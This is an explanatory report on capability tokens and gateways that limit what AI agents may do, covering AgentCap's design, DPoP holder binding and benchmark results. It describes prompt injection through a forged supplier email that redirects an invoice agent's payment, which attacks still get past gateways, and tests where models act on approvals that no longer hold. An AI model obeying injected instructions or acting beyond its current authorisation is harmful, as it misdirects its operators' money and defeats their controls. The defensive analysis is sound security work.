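# Capability tokens for AI systems: making authority to act depend on compliance, and where this fails

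## What a capability token is and why it is proposed for AI

A capability token is an unforgeable record, usually a signed piece of data, that lets its holder perform specified actions on specified resources within set limits. One token might let a program read a single folder until noon, and another might let it pay invoices of up to €5,000 from suppliers on a fixed list. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1960s to stop programs on a shared machine from interfering with one another. Security engineers now propose it for AI agents, which use a language model to call software tools, send messages and change records with little human supervision.

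Capability tokens could also help govern AI systems. The party that signs the tokens, the issuer, could make them expire after a short time and renew them only while the AI system and the company operating it meet stated conditions. The system would then lose its authority to act unless someone decided to extend it.

AI researchers use "capability" to mean what a model is able to do, while security engineers use it to mean a permission. A capability token controls an AI system's operational authority, meaning what the system is currently permitted to do in the world, and doesn't change what the model is able to do. Zhu and Cai (2026) make the same distinction in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, their review of research on agents, noting that a model may reason well but have no authority to act, while a weak model may have broad credentials.

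A company might have an AI agent pay the invoices that arrive by email. The agent compares each invoice with a purchase order and the supplier register, then instructs the company's payment service to send the money. It needs real authority to do this, which gives attackers a reason to steal that authority. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade outlet, reports on security guidance that warns of this kind of case, in which a compromised agent with excessive permissions approves payments while the audit logs look legitimate.

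### Access lists and capabilities

The company will probably run several agents, and somebody must record which of them may do what. The record amounts to a table.

| Resource | Invoice agent | Reporting agent | Travel-booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice inbox | read | nothing | nothing |
| Supplier register | read | read | nothing |
| Payment service | pay up to €5,000 | nothing | pay up to €1,000 |
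| Ledger | read, add entries | read | nothing |

In a table of access rights, each row is an access list, which belongs to a resource and shows everyone who may use it. Each column is a set of capabilities, which belongs to an agent and shows everything that agent may use. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) use such a table in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, a proposal from Accenture Labs, to argue that AI agents call for capabilities rather than access lists.

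At any given moment, the rows and the columns hold the same information, but they lead to different checks when an agent makes a request. Under an access list, the invoice agent names the payment service, and the service looks up the agent on the list. Under capabilities, the agent presents a token, which the service checks.

The two approaches also differ when one agent needs to give permission to another. Suppose the invoice agent starts a helper for ten minutes to deal with a backlog. With access lists, an administrator must add the helper to the list of every resource it needs, then remove it afterwards. With capabilities, the invoice agent can give the helper a token that grants only part of its own authority. Subramanian and Sengupta prefer tokens mainly because they expect agents to be numerous, short-lived and spread over many organisations.

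Access lists have some advantages over tokens. The owner of the payment service can see everyone who may pay, and can end someone's access by deleting one entry. Tokens are instead kept by their holders. Subramanian and Sengupta concede that cancelling a token is extremely hard, perhaps impossible, if the receiving service validates it entirely offline. In most cases, they would accept the delay of a network check so that tokens can be cancelled.

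### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Most computers use ambient authority, which means a program has permission because of its identity or where it runs, and doesn't have to present a specific token. If the finance director starts a text editor on Unix or Windows, the editor can open any file the director can, just by giving the file's name.

Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes how this goes wrong, using what he calls a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed, about the timesharing company Tymshare. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers had given it a licence to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for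 debugging output. Because the compiler had its licence, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing records were lost.

The compiler used its own right to access the billing file on behalf of a user who had no such right, and it had no way to tell that it was doing so. This made it a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for their purpose.

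Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse file names in its own directory, but some users had good reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The engineers tried a system call that let the compiler state whether it was using the user's authority or its own, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. By Hardy's last count, the rule for whether a program could open a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

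Capabilities prevent this problem because a capability both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one, and knowing the file's name would not help. Hardy also reported that capability systems were smaller than comparable systems with access lists. He was senior architect at a company with its own capability-based operating system, so that claim deserves more caution than his account of the compiler.

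He warned that systems that added capabilities on top of the older mechanisms sometimes lost more from the combined drawbacks than they gained from the combined benefits. This applies directly to AI. If an invoice agent carries a carefully limited payment token but runs on a laptop where the finance director is logged in to the bank, the token does little to limit its payments, because the agent may be able to use the director's login.

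### Attenuation, and the move from operating systems to the web

Attenuation means deriving a token that grants no more than the token it comes from. Subramanian and Sengupta give the example of booking a holiday. A user gives a coordinating agent a token with a $5,000 budget. The coordinator then gives a flight-booking agent a token with a $1,500 budget, which lets it hold seats but not yet buy them. An airline that receives the second token can trace the chain of tokens back to the user and refuse the request if any token grants more than the one before it.

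Checking that delegated authority is narrower than the original is easy for a sum of money and harder for a purpose such as "reasonable travel costs". Subramanian and Sengupta note that what counts as narrower depends on the domain. Attenuation also limits each delegation separately, so four helpers with 1,500 dollars each could together spend 6,000, more than the coordinator's 5,000, unless something tracks their total spending.

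*Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's 1984 book on capability machines, dates the word "capability" to 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT used it in the design of a hypothetical operating system. Several earlier machines had addressed memory in a similar way. In the MIT design, each computation ran with a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and indicated whether the computation could read, write or execute it. The operating system managed the list, so a program could use its capabilities but could not forge new ones.

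Hardy's company built a whole operating system, KeyKOS, on this principle. The mainstream went the other way and kept user accounts with ambient authority.

On the web, no single operating system controls both the program that asks and the service that answers, so capability tokens rely on cryptography instead of protected memory to prevent forgery. One example is macaroons, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014. The issuer takes a secret key K and an identifier and computes a code, s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier). HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can reproduce without the key. To add a restriction c₁, such as "only before noon", the holder computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) and passes on s₁ without s₀. The next holder can add further restrictions in the same way, without asking the issuer, but can't remove those already there, because that would require an earlier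 code. The issuer, who knows K, can recompute the whole chain to verify the token.

### Why AI agents revived the idea

A conventional payments program makes the calls its developers wrote, and a reviewer can read the code and list them. An AI agent chooses its actions while it runs, which makes it hard to apply least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions may not be fully predictable at deployment.

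NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes what can happen when nobody settles the question. Agents given broad instructions may try several routes to a goal and use tools or data that nobody expected. With wide access, they can delete whole datasets. Even tightly limited agents may exploit a vulnerability or obtain an unsecured credential.

Agents also read text that strangers wrote. An invoice may include a notice that the supplier has changed banks and that payment should go to a new account. Planting text in material that an AI system reads, to redirect what the system does, is called prompt injection. It puts the invoice agent in the same position as Hardy's compiler, because the agent has authority over the company's money that the sender lacks.

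This remedy only partly works for language models. The compiler's code would have specified which capability to use for each purpose, whereas a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text and then decides which capability to use. A model with a token to pay any supplier can still pay the wrong one. An attacker can do much less with a token limited to one payee and one amount.

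Developers in a hurry often give an agent a long-lived key to an outside service. Anyone who obtains the key can use it, and the NIST post notes that such keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. Some users give agents their own passwords. Others run the agent under their own account, which is again ambient authority, this time held by an agent that can be influenced by the email it reads. Many agents run for only a few minutes, but their credentials may keep working long afterward. Fisher and Galluzzo drew on public comments and talks with people in the industry, and they give no figures for how common each practice is.

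Asking a person to approve every action may seem simpler, but it can lead to consent fatigue, according to the same post. People who must click "allow" all day stop reading what they allow. Someone who approves forty invoices an hour is probably not checking each one. With a token, a person sets the limits once in advance, with some care, and software enforces them on every call.

Training the model to refuse bad instructions also helps, but an attacker can try to persuade the model to follow them. Ordinary software that compares an amount with a limit cannot be persuaded. Subramanian and Sengupta would therefore keep signing keys in a separate module that the language model cannot read, so that an injected instruction could not make the model reveal them.

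### How far the standards bodies have got

NIST opened its concept paper for comment in February 2026. The paper proposed a demonstration project that would apply existing standards to agents. These include OAuth, the common web standard for issuing access tokens, and the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and relies on OAuth for authorisation. The first phase would cover only agents inside an enterprise, not those from untrusted outside sources.

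According to the August post, much of the groundwork already exists. Developers can issue short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens today, and can use an OAuth extension to tie a token to a key that its holder must prove it has. Newer specifications are meant to carry the context of an authorisation down a chain of agents, so that authority narrows with each delegation. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

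*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten tenets. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, an agent should have its own identity, its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the rules on what it may do should stay separate from what it decides to try. According to the same article, the concept paper drew more than 600 responses, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. A practice guide with worked examples is still to come.

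Most of the parts of a token system are therefore available, but there is no agreement on how to assemble them for agents. Consistent with this, Zhu and Cai, whose review covers work up to the end of August 2026, judge that the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents exchange tasks, make systems easier to connect but do not establish trustworthy delegation.

Conditional renewal, which would make an agent's authority depend on regular evidence that the agent and its operator are behaving well, is even further off. The closest the concept paper comes is a question about whether authorisation policies can change when an agent's context changes, for instance when it gains new tools. Zhu and Cai come closer in spirit. They propose widening what an agent may do only where evidence supports bounded authority, failure detection, safe recovery and human control, but they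 present this as a heuristic, without a score or certificate.

### Permission to act, to compute and to operate

Permission for AI can apply to a tool call, to computation or to a whole organisation, and refusing it has a different effect in each case. A capability token covers tool calls. Without one, the invoice agent cannot pay anybody, but the model behind it keeps running and may be serving thousands of other customers.

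A chip licence covers computation. Under proposals for offline licensing, a chip stops computing once it has used up the allowance in a signed licence, which halts everything on that chip, harmless or not. With a legal permit, a regulator allows an organisation, such as a company, to develop or operate a system. If the regulator withdraws the permit, the activity stops only when people comply or a court makes them.

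The same reasoning applies to all of these because they can expire and come up for renewal. But they are poor substitutes for one another. For example, a company with a valid permit and licensed chips can still give its invoice agent the password to the main bank account.

### From evidence to renewal or refusal

For the invoice agent, a cycle might begin with the issuer checking evidence of compliance: the model is the version that the auditors tested, the payment logs are arriving complete, and an accountant has reviewed yesterday's exceptions. If the evidence is good enough, the issuer signs a token that lets the agent pay listed suppliers up to €5,000 per invoice for one hour. Every payment instruction then passes through a gateway, an enforcement point between the agent and its tools, which refuses any call without a valid token. When the token expires, the issuer checks fresh evidence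 and either signs a new one or withholds renewal. Without renewal, the agent can still draft payments but cannot send them.

An issuer can also revoke a token, which means cancelling it before it expires. For this to work, someone has to notice the trouble, have the power to cancel, and notify every gateway before the next payment goes out. With expiry, authority ends on its own unless someone acts to continue it.

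Suppose the payment logs stop arriving on a Friday evening and nobody notices. An agent with a permanent token keeps paying invoices all weekend, even if the token is easy to revoke. If the token instead lasts one hour and the issuer renews it only when the logs are complete, the agent stops within the hour. It would also stop if the issuer's server crashed, leaving suppliers unpaid even though the logs were complete. A company that tires of such interruptions may write a script that renews the token every hour without checking the logs. The tokens still expire on schedule, but the agent again keeps its authority until somebody intervenes.

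## How a gateway checks a token before an action

The gateway is the last point at which software can stop the invoice agent from paying the wrong account. How much it can catch depends on what the token contains and what the issuer checked before signing it. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes one complete design, built at Virginia Tech, and tests it on two public collections of attacks.

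In AgentCap, the agent reaches its tools only through a wrapper built on the Model Context Protocol. When the model proposes a tool call, the wrapper passes the proposal to the issuer, a policy engine, which signs a token if it approves. The agent presents the token with the call, and the gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to the tool. AgentCap makes a new decision for each proposed call, whereas an hourly token would cover every invoice the agent pays in that hour.

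### What the issuer checks

Each request identifies the agent, the session, the capability it wants and the parameters of the call, such as the payee and the amount. It also includes a declared intent, a label such as "pay bill" that the model picks from a fixed list. The policy engine signs a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

- The agent is not in a sandbox, where AgentCap confines agents after repeated anomalies.
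- The capability exists in the policy's catalogue.
- Every protected parameter has support from a source that the policy trusts.
- The policy permits the declared intent for this capability.
- The agent's trust score, which falls after refusals and anomalous results, is high enough.
- The agent already holds valid tokens, in the same session, for every capability that this one depends on.
- The new token would not give the agent a forbidden combination of capabilities.

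The declared intent is weak evidence because the model supplies it. A hijacked model can declare "pay bill" while sending money to a thief. Suresh and Gao use the declared intent only to stop an agent from using a token issued for a different purpose. They rely on the protected-parameter condition to catch the theft.

Forbidden combinations cover capabilities that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, in a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, Suresh and Gao prevented any agent from having access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside world at the same time. Such rules can conflict with prerequisites. Their analysis program, which examines a policy before anyone uses it, found that no agent could ever delete a customer's record, because the prerequisite for deletion conflicted with the exclusion rules. They corrected a similar mistake in their banking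 policy. Both mistakes would have blocked legitimate work without letting an attack through, but a company could easily respond by loosening the rules too far.

### Why the model cannot issue its own token

The policy engine signs tokens with a private key that the model can't access. Anyone with the matching public key can verify a signature, but can't use that key to produce one. The signature check fails if the model forges a token or changes a genuine one, for example by extending its expiry by an hour. The model can influence the policy engine only through the contents of its request, which the engine compares with fixed rules.

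This separation depends on where the check takes place. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a mechanism that uses tokens in two places. It adds a signed, expiring token to the model's instructions, which state that high-risk calls require it. The model can ignore these instructions, so they are only advice. Independently, the software that runs the tools refuses any high-risk call without a valid token, so a hijacked model can attempt a forbidden call but can't carry it out.

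### What the gateway checks

AgentCap's tokens have thirteen fields. A token for one invoice payment might contain the following.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | a unique code |
| Agent | invoice agent |
| Action | write |
| Resource | transfers from the company's account |
| Declared intent | pay bill |
| Session | Tuesday morning's invoices |
| Trust score at issue | 0.8 |
| Time of issue | 10:00:00 |
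| Expiry | 10:00:30 |
| Call budget | 1 |
| Prerequisites | read the account balance |
| Exclusion groups | financial writes |
| Audit record | reference to the logged decision |

The gateway first verifies the token's signature, which it can do without contacting the issuer. It then checks that the token has not expired or been revoked, that it has calls left in its budget, that the agent presenting it is the one named in it, and that it permits the requested action on the requested resource. The gateway forwards the call only if every check succeeds.

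The gateway needs records outside the token to check whether the token has been revoked and how much of its budget remains. The signed budget is 1 when the policy engine issues the token and is still 1 after the agent has made the payment, because changing a signed field would invalidate the signature. The gateway therefore has to keep its own count. A gateway that lost its records in a crash, or two gateways that did not share them, could accept the same token twice.

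### A genuine payment and an injected one

In Suresh and Gao's banking policy, a token for the send_money tool lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The agent needs a trust score of at least 0.8 and must hold a token for checking the balance. The policy also makes the recipient a protected parameter, so the policy engine refuses any recipient whose only support comes from untrusted content.

To apply this rule to the invoice agent, the company must first decide which sources to trust. It might trust the finance team's instructions and the bank details in the supplier register, which the agent can read but not change, and label the contents of incoming email as untrusted.

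Suppose a stationery supplier sends a genuine invoice for €1,840. The agent matches it with a purchase order, checks the balance and proposes a payment to the account printed on the invoice. That account is also in the supplier register, so the recipient has trusted support even though the number also appeared in an email. The policy engine signs a token at 10:00:00, the gateway forwards the payment, and the remaining budget falls to zero. If the agent presents the token again, the gateway refuses it. The gateway would also refuse a first attempt at 10:00:31, because the token would have expired.

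The next email appears to come from the same supplier and gives a new bank account. The model treats it as genuine and proposes a payment to that account with the intent "pay bill". The request is otherwise in order, since the agent is in good standing, the intent is on the list and the balance is sufficient. But the new account number appears only in the email, so the policy engine refuses to sign. It logs the reason and returns it to the agent, which can carry on with the other invoices.

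The gateway will also refuse a payment to a supplier that really has changed banks, so somebody will have to telephone the supplier and update the register. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different gateway. On a small set of banking tasks without attacks, a strict list of permitted payees cut the completion rate from 100% to 80% because it blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee.

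The rule protects only the recipient, not the amount. If an email led the agent to pay the stationery supplier €4,840 instead of €1,840, the gateway would allow the payment unless the company had also protected the amount and designated the purchase order as the trusted source for it.

Returning a reason for each refusal also has a drawback, because an attacker can use the reasons to work out the rules. Subramanian and Sengupta therefore recommend that a credential store give the same message for every refusal. However, agents recover much better with an explanation. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), agents safely completed 9 of 100 attacked tasks without structured reasons for refusals, 37 with them, and 55 when they used the reasons to make a new plan.

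### Tokens that work only for their holder

Access tokens on the web are commonly bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use.

Credentials of this kind are common in software for AI agents. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source Model Context Protocol servers in which 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. It also describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of the software package Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malicious code also started AI tools already installed on those machines to search for secrets.

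A gateway can guard against stolen tokens if each token is tied to a key that its holder keeps. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, specifies an internet standard for doing this. The client creates a public and a private key and proves to the issuer that it holds the private key. The issuer then links the token to the public key. With each request, the client signs a new proof containing the HTTP method, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the token changes. The receiving service checks that the proof was signed with the key linked to the token and that it matches the token and the address. A thief who has copied only the token can't produce this proof because they don't have the private key.

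Subramanian and Sengupta propose a simpler exchange for the same purpose, in which the service sends the agent a random string and the agent signs it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) reports a small test of holder binding. Its intermediary for tool calls, about 160 lines of Python, checks the signature, revocation, holder and restrictions on every call. A replayed stolen token was accepted by the ordinary agent software but rejected by the intermediary. The test shows the check works as designed, but it doesn't measure how often thieves would get around it.

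AgentCap's tokens name the agent, and the gateway checks the identity of the agent presenting it. Suresh and Gao do not describe the agent proving its identity with a key it holds, so their design depends on the wrapper and the connection to establish which agent is calling.

Holder binding does not protect against an attacker who controls the legitimate holder. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that malicious code running inside a client can use the client's key, and they put this threat outside the scope of their standard. An invoice agent hijacked by prompt injection poses a similar problem, because its requests carry valid proofs. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that the standard also does not specify which actions a token authorises. The standard's proofs cover the method and address of a request but not the body, where a payment service would normally expect the payee and the amount.

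Ganesan would keep the keys in secure hardware, under the control of a separate program that signs only for agents it launched. For a high-risk action, that program would send a summary to a person's phone, and the person's approval would cover that one action. He has not yet built a full implementation.

### Tokens for one exact action

AgentCap's tokens also have no fields for the payee or the amount. The policy engine examines both before signing, but the gateway can't detect whether either has changed since by checking that the action and resource match. AgentCap must therefore trust its wrapper to forward the parameters that the policy engine approved.

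A token can avoid this dependence by including a hash of the complete action. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, proposes "toll-bounded" tokens that do so, and that also include a hash of the information used to approve the action. The scheme borrows from insurance. Before a risky action, the runtime, which is the software between the model and its tools, estimates how much worse the action could turn out than a fixed safe alternative. For a large payment, the alternative is a draft that waits for a person's approval. The runtime adds a safety margin to the estimate, and the result is the action's toll. It issues a token only if the toll fits within what remains of a reserve:

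remaining reserve = initial reserve − sum of the tolls already charged

Suppose the company sets a reserve of €10,000 for the day and the runtime charges a toll of €400 for one large invoice. The runtime deducts the €400 and signs a token containing the hash of that payment, the hash of the records it consulted, the maximum toll and an expiry time. Just before paying, it checks the payment and the records against these hashes. If someone has changed the supplier's bank details, or a colleague has already paid the invoice by hand, the records no longer match. The runtime must then recalculate the toll or fall back on the draft. The check catches only changes to records that the hash covers.

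Chen's experiments measure how much an agent may do at each level of reserve, not how well the tokens resist attackers. The reserve needed to release half of the agents' actions varied by a factor of 22 across four test environments, so a company could not just copy another company's figure. Chen also excludes stolen credentials and a compromised executor from the protection he claims.

Real products have had the faults that exact binding is meant to prevent. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 published security advisories for since-fixed faults in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In twelve, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that it had not displayed. In the other five, an approval still applied after a relevant change. For example, one product would run an approved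 script even after someone had rewritten it.

Agents rarely detect such changes unprompted. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, changed partway through. Their instructions permitted the action only while both still held. Without a notice of the change, four of the models each went ahead without authority in 25 to 34 of 36 runs. The fifth, Claude Fable 5, did so in 17 of the 22 runs that its provider allowed it to answer. A timely notice almost eliminated the problem for the three strongest models, but the two smaller ones still made 10 and 15 unauthorised changes. These results support checking again at the moment of payment, whether or not the agent treats its approval as valid.

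Even an up-to-date check can go wrong if the gateway examines each piece of evidence separately. Suppose Anna approves a payment when the supplier's record is at version 7. Someone then edits the record, and Ben approves the payment at version 8 but later withdraws his approval. The gateway could combine Anna's approval, which is still in force, with Ben's evidence that version 8 is current. Both pieces are genuine, but no approval still in force covers a payment under version 8. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval to satisfy every condition. He also requires the payment service to make the check and the payment in one indivisible step, so that nothing can change between them.

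That is difficult when separate services hold the approvals and the money. In his design, the approval service issues a short-lived reservation for the exact payment, and the payment service uses up the reservation when it pays. An unused reservation stays valid until it expires, even if someone withdraws the original approval.

### Why one use per token can still mean two payments

A budget of one call prevents the agent from using the same token twice, but the agent may still pay twice. Xu and colleagues describe an agent with permission to transfer $500. The transfer succeeds, but the confirmation is lost, so the agent assumes the transfer failed and asks again. An issuer that tracks only used tokens treats this as a new request and signs a new token, which lets the second transfer through.

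Agents often make such requests. Xu and colleagues ran 10,152 trials with uncertain outcomes on three families of models, and the agent proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of the trials. The rate was 58% when the confirmation was lost and 46% after a timeout. Several existing defences, including the policy system Progent, allowed every repeat for which the issuer had signed a new token. AgentCap's seven conditions don't cover whether someone has already paid the invoice, so its issuer would apparently sign a second token too.

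Their solution is to keep a lasting record of each approval, identified by the action and the user's confirmation rather than by the token, so that all the tokens an agent requests for that approval draw on the same record. The payment service also receives a fixed reference for each payment, so a retry returns the earlier result instead of moving the money again. If the service does not support such references, a crash can still lead to duplicate payments. In their tests, an ordinary server database prevented duplicates equally well without any token that carries the details. Because the protection comes from the record, a company that adopts capability tokens still has to keep one.

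### AgentCap's results

AgentDojo gives the agent more to do than the other test, InjecAgent. It simulates banking, travel booking, a Slack workspace and office work, and its attacks are prompt injections that the agent encounters while carrying out a user's task. Suresh and Gao ran all 97 of its tasks without attacks and all 949 combinations of a task and an attack. They also ran 1,054 InjecAgent attacks, designed to make an agent cause direct harm or leak data, and built 51 attack-free cases for comparison. They ran each test on two OpenAI models, with and without AgentCap.

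| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without → with AgentCap | Loss in completion without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

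The reductions are large, and on AgentDojo they come with only a small loss in completed tasks. Without attacks, GPT-4o completed about three fewer of the 97 tasks and GPT-5.4 about seven fewer. On InjecAgent, GPT-4o completed noticeably less of its legitimate work. AgentCap blocks a legitimate call if a prerequisite is missing, the call would create a forbidden combination, or a protected parameter lacks trusted support.

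The attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o fell into three groups. Some aimed only to make the model write something, which a gateway in front of the tools cannot prevent. Others changed parameters that the policy did not protect, as with the inflated invoice. The rest supplied a value for a protected parameter through a field that the policy's author had forgotten to label as untrusted. Better policies could stop the last two groups if someone found the gaps first.

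Suresh and Gao also tested simpler restrictions in a constructed scenario with three malicious calls. An agent with ambient authority made all three, and AgentCap blocked them while completing the intended work. A version limited only by token lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before the call budget ran out. Short lifetimes and small call budgets limit how much an attacker can do, but they don't block a fraudulent payment made within those limits.

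Issuing and checking tokens adds little delay. Issuing a token took a median of 66.9 microseconds and checking one took 79.9, or about 0.15 milliseconds in total. Communication between services takes longer. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a complete protected write took 47 to 57 milliseconds, and his checks accounted for less than one millisecond of that on average.

### How far the results can be trusted

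The comparison with Progent is less clear than the headline figures. Progent also enforces rules outside the model, but in this test the model generated the rules for each task at run time. Suresh and Gao report that AgentCap let fewer attacks through than Progent. With GPT-4o, AgentCap also completed more tasks, 78.35% versus 68.04% without attacks and 74.88% versus 59.64% under attack. They explain that Progent's rules often permitted only the parameter values that the model had predicted.

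Progent's developers obtained better results from their system than AgentCap's developers did. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% in its developers' revised AgentDojo evaluation with GPT-4o. Task completion without attacks fell from 79.4% to 76.3%, a loss of 3.1 points, the same as AgentCap's. The two evaluations are not directly comparable, because the starting rates differ and Suresh and Gao restored two travel attacks that Progent's released software leaves out. Still, AgentCap's advantage over Progent comes from a test that AgentCap's own developers ran. That test also compared policies that people wrote in advance with policies that a model wrote on the spot, so some of the difference may come from who wrote the rules.

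Suresh and Gao wrote their policies from the descriptions of the tools and of the users' tasks. They fixed the policies before the evaluation and included no rules aimed at particular attack texts, which is a fair way to avoid tuning a defence to the attacks. But they designed the policies around the same tasks that the benchmark then used to measure lost work, and for InjecAgent they also had a list showing the legitimate tool for each task. A company's invoice agent will meet requests that nobody described beforehand, so it will probably lose more legitimate work than the main results suggest.

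Each figure comes from a single run, so the variation between runs is unknown. Many of the 949 AgentDojo attacks share a task or an attacker's goal, so they aren't independent trials. Even if they were, zero successes would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that 560 of the attacks were in office work and only 144 in banking, so the overall rate is relatively weak evidence about payments. The attacks were also fixed, whereas a determined attacker could study the policy and target its gaps.

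The benefit of a gateway also depends on how easily the model is fooled. The *aiAuthZ* tests covered 20 combinations of banking task and attack, and no attack succeeded against two models from 2026, even without a gateway. These models still made some tool calls that the attacker wanted, and the gateway blocked seven of them. For those models on those tasks, the payee list reduced useful work without lowering the attack success rate, which was already zero.

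AgentCap's guarantee assumes that the policy engine, wrapper, gateway and keys are sound, that no call can reach a tool by another route, and that the policy's labels are correct. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels in their own system, which also relies on an earlier check of authority. None of 9,584 test cases led to an unsafe action when the labels were correct, but 9,302 did when they marked tools that change things as read-only.

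## How compliance is judged when a token is issued or renewed

A gateway enforces the issuer's decision without checking the evidence behind it. If the issuer renews a token on poor evidence, the agent still keeps its authority for another period. In practice, "compliant" means that the agent passed the issuer's checks, which may cover much less than the law, a contract or the company's own policy requires.

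An issuer can draw on four kinds of evidence. For the invoice agent, they might look like this.

| Evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct so far | No refused or suspicious calls among the last 500 | Whether anyone would have noticed a bad one |
| Unchanged configuration | The same model, program and tools as on the day of approval | Whether that configuration was safe to begin with |
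| Passed evaluation | The agent rejected all the forged invoices in a test set | Whether real forgeries resemble the test |
| Auditor's statement | An accountant signed off yesterday's exceptions | How closely the accountant looked |

Cryptography can make such evidence harder to fake. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to do this for evaluations. The auditor and the model's provider load the model, the test program and the test data into a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a computation and encrypts its memory. The hardware signs the result, and a public registry publishes it, so users can later check that they are using the model that passed. The prototype cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary inference on a CPU and 21.7 times as much as ordinary inference on a GPU. A company might accept that cost for each new version of a model, but probably not for each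 hourly renewal. The signature proves that a particular model produced a particular result, but not that the test measured anything useful.

### A trust score built from conduct

The trust score that AgentCap's policy engine checks before signing a token is a number t between 0 and 1. Each outcome changes it by one of two rules:

after a normal outcome, t becomes t + r(1 − t)

after an anomaly, t becomes t(1 − d)

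By default, an agent's score starts at 0.8, r is 0.01 and d is 0.3. A normal outcome therefore closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, while an anomaly removes 30% of the score. Suresh and Gao treat a request as an anomaly if AgentCap refuses it, or if the call completes and the surrounding software labels it anomalous.

One anomaly lowers the invoice agent's score from 0.8 to 0.56. The gap to 1 is now 0.44, and each normal outcome multiplies it by 0.99. The score returns to 0.8 once the gap shrinks to 0.20, which takes 79 normal outcomes, the smallest n for which 0.44 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.20. Because the banking policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments, a single anomaly stops the agent from paying anyone until it has made 79 other calls with normal outcomes, such as reading invoices and checking the balance.

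An agent with invoices left to pay may well try again sooner. A second attempt at a score of 0.56 fails, and because refusals count as anomalies, the score drops to 0.392. A third attempt lowers it to 0.274. Below 0.3, AgentCap revokes all the agent's tokens and confines it to a sandbox, so one false alarm and two retries are enough to trigger this.

The same rules determine where the score settles over time. If a fraction a of all outcomes are anomalies, and they occur independently of the score, the expected next score is

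(1 − a)[t + r(1 − t)] + a·t(1 − d)

Setting this equal to t gives the long-run mean:

(1 − a)r / ((1 − a)r + ad)

| Anomaly rate | Long-run mean score |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.97 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.77 |
| 1 in 50 | 0.62 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.39 |

The mean score falls below the payment threshold of 0.8 once anomalies are more frequent than about 1 in 121 calls. Because the score fluctuates around its mean, an agent with one anomaly in 100 calls would repeatedly lose and regain its authority to pay. This calculation leaves out sandboxing, which would interrupt the sequence. An honest agent could easily have that many anomalies, because AgentCap refuses some legitimate calls even when nobody is attacking.

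Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings. AgentCap sandboxed a misbehaving agent after one to ten anomalies, and it authorised the one legitimate request in every trial. Three anomalies led to the sandbox whether the recovery rate r was 0.005 or 0.05, but an honest agent would need 158 normal outcomes to recover from one anomaly at the lower rate and 16 at the higher. With a gentler penalty (d = 0.1), an honest agent with one anomaly in 100 calls would average 0.91, well above the threshold, but a hijacked agent could make ten bad attempts before AgentCap confined it.

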